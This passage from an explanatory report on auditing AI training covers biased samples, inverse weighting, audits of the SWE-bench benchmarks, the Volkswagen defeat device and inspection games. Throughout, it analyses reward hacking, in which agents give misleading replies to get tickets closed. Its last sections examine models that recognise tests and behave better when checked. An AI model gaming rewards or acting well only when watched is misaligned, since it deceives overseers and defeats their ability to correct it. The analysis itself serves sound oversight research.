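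The experiment shows that audits can steer training even when the updates are noisy and come in finite steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. It can't show how many audits a realistic task would need, because its errors were easy to find and remove. At the start, 56% of accepted responses were wrong, so more than half of the audits found an error. At the support desk, only 2.5% of accepted tickets are wrong, so 72 audits would find about two errors. Most errors in the experiment also presumably came from the same shortcut, so discouraging a few of them discouraged nearly all.

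The model could already solve the task in 30.5% of its attempts, so the audits only had to make it use that ability more often. An agent that doesn't yet know how to solve a ticket gets less help from learning that its answer was wrong. A harder test would use programming problems with an incomplete test suite, where wrong programs pass for many different reasons and the model keeps finding new ways to pass.

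## Samples that miss the fault, and agents that anticipate the check

Moya and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce. Real audits cover far fewer, and the cases they leave out are rarely random. An auditor can judge every case correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, either because the cases she checked differ from the rest or because checking a case changed its outcome.

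### Replies the agent no longer gives

A random sample of this month's tickets covers only the replies the agent gave this month. With the bug that loses every closing click after one kind of reply, the agent soon stops giving that reply, so only about 175 flags in a million are wrong. A batch of 299 calls, enough to find a fault on 1% of tickets, would find one of these wrong flags about 5% of the time. Otherwise, the company would conclude that the log is sound while the agent kept avoiding its best reply.

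It would take about 17,000 random calls to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. Calling just three customers is enough if the agent has given them the abandoned reply. That reply solves 80% of tickets, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of their three tickets will be solved but have a flag of 0.

Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, study when data from a fixed policy can distinguish two models. In their models, the next observation can depend on the whole history through a finite number of internal states. The earlier proofs about flags covered explanations that make the same predictions under every policy. Here the two models' predictions can differ, but if they differ only after an action the policy never takes, data from that policy leaves the odds between the models unchanged.

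One example is a maze with two actions, "wait" and "run". In one model, the world stores its first signal, left or right, and shows it again when the agent runs. In the other, every signal is a coin toss. An agent that always waits sees coin tosses in both models, so it learns nothing about which is correct, even though it passes through both of the first model's memory states. If it waited, saw "left", then ran and saw "right", it could reject the memory model. Visiting every state is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to take the action that distinguishes the models there.

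Another example is a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery. The records include the route and the late deliveries, but they can't show whether delays last into the next period, because the planner sent nothing on the route during that period. Similarly, a company that takes its support agent off a product for a day after a run of complaints can't tell from its records whether the agent's problem would have lasted into that day.

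Murjani and Patel's algorithm looks for pairs of internal states, one from each model, that the policy can reach together and where some available action would give different results. If there are none, more data from that policy won't help distinguish the models. If the company then allows the actions the policy leaves out, the algorithm finds the shortest experiment that would distinguish them. The algorithm agreed with an exhaustive check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried.

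In four small test problems, acting at random worked about as well as a designed experiment. But in a corridor where the revealing action comes at the eighth step, a random agent gets there only about once in 256 attempts. With five attempts, the designed experiment produced 50 times more evidence, on a logarithmic scale, than acting at random did. The method needs two models written in advance, so it can't be used to find a fault that nobody has thought of.

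### Faults that appear only in rare conditions

Even an auditor who can test any situation she likes may have too many to try. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, give an example with M branches and M possible policies. Each policy does something unusual on one branch only, and all of them earn the same reward. The auditor can ask what the deployed policy would do on any branch, but the answer is informative only if she picks the right one. After n questions, her chance of naming the policy is at most

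(n + 1) / M

With 1,000 branches, it takes at least 949 questions to be right 95% of the time. If each branch stood for a combination of 20 yes-or-no features of a ticket, there would be over a million branches.

When each answer is a noisy sample, the number of audits needed is of order M/β, where β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a normal sample to a faulty one. Suppose the verifier in one of M = 147 training environments has gone from 2% errors to 7%, and the auditor doesn't know which. Then β is 0.026, and the steps of the proof imply that the auditor needs at least about 5,000 audits to keep the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed fault from adding up to more than a third.

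Shihab and colleagues stress that these results are conditional. A huge number of possible policies is not a problem if each question reveals a lot about the one in use. Many logging faults are easy to find this way because a bug in one version of the app affects every kind of ticket from that version. An auditor with a good idea of where to look can avoid making most of her calls, but what she finds there doesn't describe the other tickets.

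### An audit of the problems that models failed

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of suspicious cases. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests that serve as the verifier, and it succeeds if they all pass. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

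OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5%, the tests enforced details that the problem didn't require. One test imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that didn't use that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

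The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems, which were only 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose them because a model often failed them, which is what a faulty test would cause. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, but the audit alone doesn't show how many of the 362 unaudited problems are also faulty.

Since o3 solved those 362 problems consistently, their tests probably don't reject many correct answers. But tests that accept wrong answers make a problem look easy, so problems with such tests are more likely to be among those OpenAI left out of its audit. An audit of failures is therefore a poor way to find these tests, though it works well for finding tests that reject correct answers.

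A faulty test can also go unnoticed when a model remembers the published fix, because that model can pass even if the test would reject any other correct answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning for one of them drew on release notes that described the later change to the code.

Even a 16.4% fault rate is enough to affect how people interpret the scores. If no honest solution could pass the 82 faulty problems, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best model at the time, and the slow progress would have been little evidence of the models' abilities.

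### Weighting by the chance of selection

An auditor can check suspicious cases more often and still estimate the overall rate, provided she knows each case's probability of selection. Call this probability sᵢ for case i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the case is faulty and 0 if it isn't. With N cases in total,

estimated fault rate = (1/N) × sum over audited cases of yᵢ / sᵢ

Under inverse weighting, case i adds yᵢ/sᵢ to the sum with probability sᵢ and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is yᵢ, so the estimate is right on average. Moya and colleagues used this method when they audited only a quarter of accepted responses.

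Weighting the sample can't help with cases that had no chance of selection, such as OpenAI's other 362 problems. Suppose OpenAI had also reviewed a random 60 of them and found 3 faulty. Each faulty one would have counted for about six problems, adding 18 to the 82 already found. The estimate for the whole set would have been 20%, with a standard error of about 2 points.

The price of inverse weighting is extra variance. Suppose that 10% of the support desk's tickets look suspicious, perhaps because the customer wrote again after closing the ticket. The flag is wrong on 11% of those and 1% of the others, or 2% overall. The company has 10,000 tickets and can make 200 calls:

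| How the company divides its calls | Wrong flags found, on average | Rate without weighting | Standard error with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 2% | 1.0 points |
| 52 suspicious, 148 others | about 7 | 3.6% | 0.9 points |
| 180 suspicious, 20 others | 20 | 10% | 2.0 points |

The division in the middle row is the most precise, but it is only slightly better than a random sample. In the last row, each unsuspicious ticket represents 450, so a single wrong flag among those 20 raises the estimate by 4.5 points. The resulting estimate is no more precise than one from 48 random calls. An engineer trying to find the bug might still prefer that row, because it yields five times as many examples. Whichever division the company chooses, it should record the selection probabilities when it draws the tickets, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

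A change in how the company selects tickets to audit can look like a change in the channel. Suppose it calls random customers in normal months and finds that the usual 2% of flags are wrong. Then tickets get harder, as in case A, and a worried manager has the callers check suspicious tickets instead, where 10% of flags are wrong. Without weighting the results, the company would wrongly conclude that the log had become less accurate.

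### A better denominator for SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those were reviewed closely. AI agents working under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI divided these counts by all 731 tasks, which gives 27.4% and 34.1%, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

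This avoids the likely misreading of the 59.4%, but it counts all 445 unflagged tasks as sound. If OpenAI had mixed a random sample of them in with the flagged tasks, it could have estimated how many broken tasks the filter missed and how often reviewers call a sound task broken. The filter relied partly on models' attempts at the tasks, so it may detect overly strict tests better than overly lenient ones. The engineers named lenient tests as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

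Models seem to have been passing some broken tasks, since the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 points of that score came from broken ones.

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an audit of the whole unfiltered set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. That figure is lower than OpenAI's, but it doesn't count tests that accept incomplete fixes, so the two results may not conflict.

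### When a check changes the result

Inverse weighting assumes that a case turns out the same whether or not anyone checks it. Suppose that in case B the company selects tickets for audit in advance, and a separate, working program records the clicks on those tickets. The callers find the usual gap of +2 points, but the flag rate over all tickets has fallen by 5 points, so the company concludes that the world has changed and retrains the agent on faulty flags.

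The earlier check on whether a sample is typical would catch this mistake, because the flag reads "resolved" on 80% of the audited tickets but only 75% of all tickets. Auditing about 440 tickets would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison wouldn't help if the agent misled only those customers whom the company was not going to call, because the flag could then read "resolved" on 80% of tickets in both groups.

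Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a system that behaved well only when it was being tested. US regulators certified cars by their emissions on standard laboratory driving cycles. Canis, Lattanzio and colleagues (2016) note in *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen had installed software that detected tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed.

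Researchers found the discrepancy by testing the same cars in the laboratory and on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. On the laboratory cycle, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, well below the limit of about 0.043. The report didn't name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both cars as Volkswagens.

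Volkswagen at first claimed, in effect, that the environment had changed. According to EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the company blamed technical issues and unexpected in-use conditions. Canis and colleagues add that the company initially suggested a software problem that a voluntary recall could fix.

This had some basis, since hills and traffic do affect emissions. The second Volkswagen met the limit on flat motorway at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so a road test done only in those conditions would have missed the problem. The third car, a BMW according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, generally met the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads. The organisation that commissioned the study had found other diesel cars over the limit on the road, but when Canis and colleagues wrote, regulators had accused only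 Volkswagen of using such software.

Some evidence counted against the company's explanation. Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. They also ran the road tests with warm engines, which should emit less than the cold engine at the start of the laboratory cycle. To separate the two explanations, an examiner has to keep the driving the same and vary only the signs that a test is under way. Canis and colleagues conclude that nonstandard testing was needed to reveal what the software did. Volkswagen admitted this in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from CARB, California's air regulator.

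EPA then told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find such software. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the agency would stop relying on laboratory tests alone. EPA also tested all 2015 and 2016 diesel car models on sale in the US, and in November it accused Volkswagen of using similar software in its larger diesel engines.

### Random selection after the fact

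An agent can recognise a test by its form if the test procedure is published, and predict one by its timing if the schedule is fixed. If the company audits every twentieth ticket and the agent can tell which ones those are, the agent is certain to be checked on those tickets and never on the others. If the company picks 5% at random, every ticket has the same 5% chance of being audited.

An agent doesn't need a plan to predict audits in this sense. If the company audits only on Mondays and the results affect the agent's reward, training will push an agent that can see the date towards careful replies on Mondays and towards whatever gets tickets closed on other days.

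Picking the tickets after the agent has replied and the log has recorded the flag is better still. The agent can't detect whether a ticket will be checked, because nobody has decided that when it writes its reply. Calls to real customers suit this method well, but test tickets invented by staff don't, because they may differ from real ones in ways that staff don't notice. The company also has to store the original replies and flags where neither the agent nor a later update can alter them.

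### How often to check if the agent responds

Game theorists study a similar problem in inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Suppose that breaking the rule gains g if nobody checks and loses L if somebody does, and that following the rule earns 0. With audit rate a, the expected gain from breaking the rule is

(1 − a) × g − a × L

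This is zero or less when

a ≥ g / (g + L)

For the support agent, suppose a misleading reply earns 1 for a closed ticket and an honest reply to the same difficult ticket earns 0, so g is 1. If a caller who finds a misleading reply changes its reward to −1, L is also 1 and the company has to check half of all tickets. At an audit rate of 5%, L has to be at least 19. If callers recognise only half of the misleading replies they check, the effective rate is 2.5% and L has to be 39. The earlier scheme that varies the audit rate has a drawback here too, because if the agent can tell when the rate has dropped to 2.9%, L has to be about 33.

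Rare checks with large penalties make the reward noisy, as large weights do in a sample. With a 5% audit rate and a penalty of 19, the reward for a misleading reply averages 0 with a standard deviation of 4.4. With a 50% rate and a penalty of 1, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 1. The agent needs many more examples to learn from the noisier reward. With the larger penalty, a caller's mistake also lowers the reward for an honest reply that solved the problem by 20 points.

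Emissions cases show how much the condition depends on the actual penalty. Suppose that illegal software saves a manufacturer $300 a car. US law allowed penalties of up to $37,500 a car, and at that maximum a 0.8% chance of detection would be enough. But a 1974 case against Volkswagen ended with a penalty of $120,000 for 25,000 cars, or $4.80 each, which would require a 98% chance of detection. Laboratory tests that the software could recognise had almost no chance of detecting it, so even the maximum penalty was a weak deterrent.

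Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studies when a lender should pay to check a borrower's report on a project whose outcome only the borrower knows. If the contract must fix in advance which reports the lender will check, the best arrangement is a fixed repayment, with a check only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. Townsend also shows that random checks can do better.

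At the support desk, a flag of 1 benefits the agent, and 80% of tickets have one. If the company made all its calls about those tickets, a 5% budget would cover 6.25% of them, and the necessary penalty would drop from 19 to 15. But these calls, like Moya and colleagues' audits of accepted responses, would miss the lost clicks in case B. An audit programme meant for diagnosis as well as deterrence therefore also needs some calls about tickets with a flag of 0.

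Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) review the wider theory in *Inspection Games*. If both sides choose at the same time, the usual equilibrium involves some cheating. The company checks at a rate that leaves the agent indifferent between cheating and not cheating, and the agent cheats just often enough to make the checks worth their cost. If a call costs $4 and catching a misleading reply is worth $200, the agent cheats 2% of the time. If the company instead commits in advance to checking slightly more often, it can remove the incentive to cheat. But it must then keep paying for calls that find nothing, and it may be tempted to cut them after a clean year.

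### Why a trained model may not respond

A trained model may not act like a rational player. It may not know the penalty or the audit rate, and announcing them may do nothing. But training tends to make replies with a higher average reward more common, so if misleading replies earn less on average than honest ones, training should gradually discourage them without the model having to calculate anything.

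This argument is about averages, but a model learns from particular samples. At a 5% audit rate, ten misleading replies in a row will all go unaudited 60% of the time, so the model can form a habit of misleading before it is first penalized. A model that never tries a misleading reply during training never learns that such replies are penalized. Once the company stops training the model, further penalties have no effect on it, although the company can still use audits to decide when to withdraw it.

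A more serious difficulty is that an agent may recognise the test. In 2025 and 2026, developers and independent researchers reported that language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behave differently when they do. This weakens the evidence from a clean test, although it doesn't show that every model is hiding something. Suppose the support agent's replies produce wrong acceptances on 7% of tickets in ordinary use and 2% when it recognises a check. If it recognises 80% of the checks, auditors will see a rate of 3%. They would need about 1,400 calls to distinguish that from the normal 2%, compared with 80 for the true 7%. If the agent recognises every check, no number of calls will reveal the difference.
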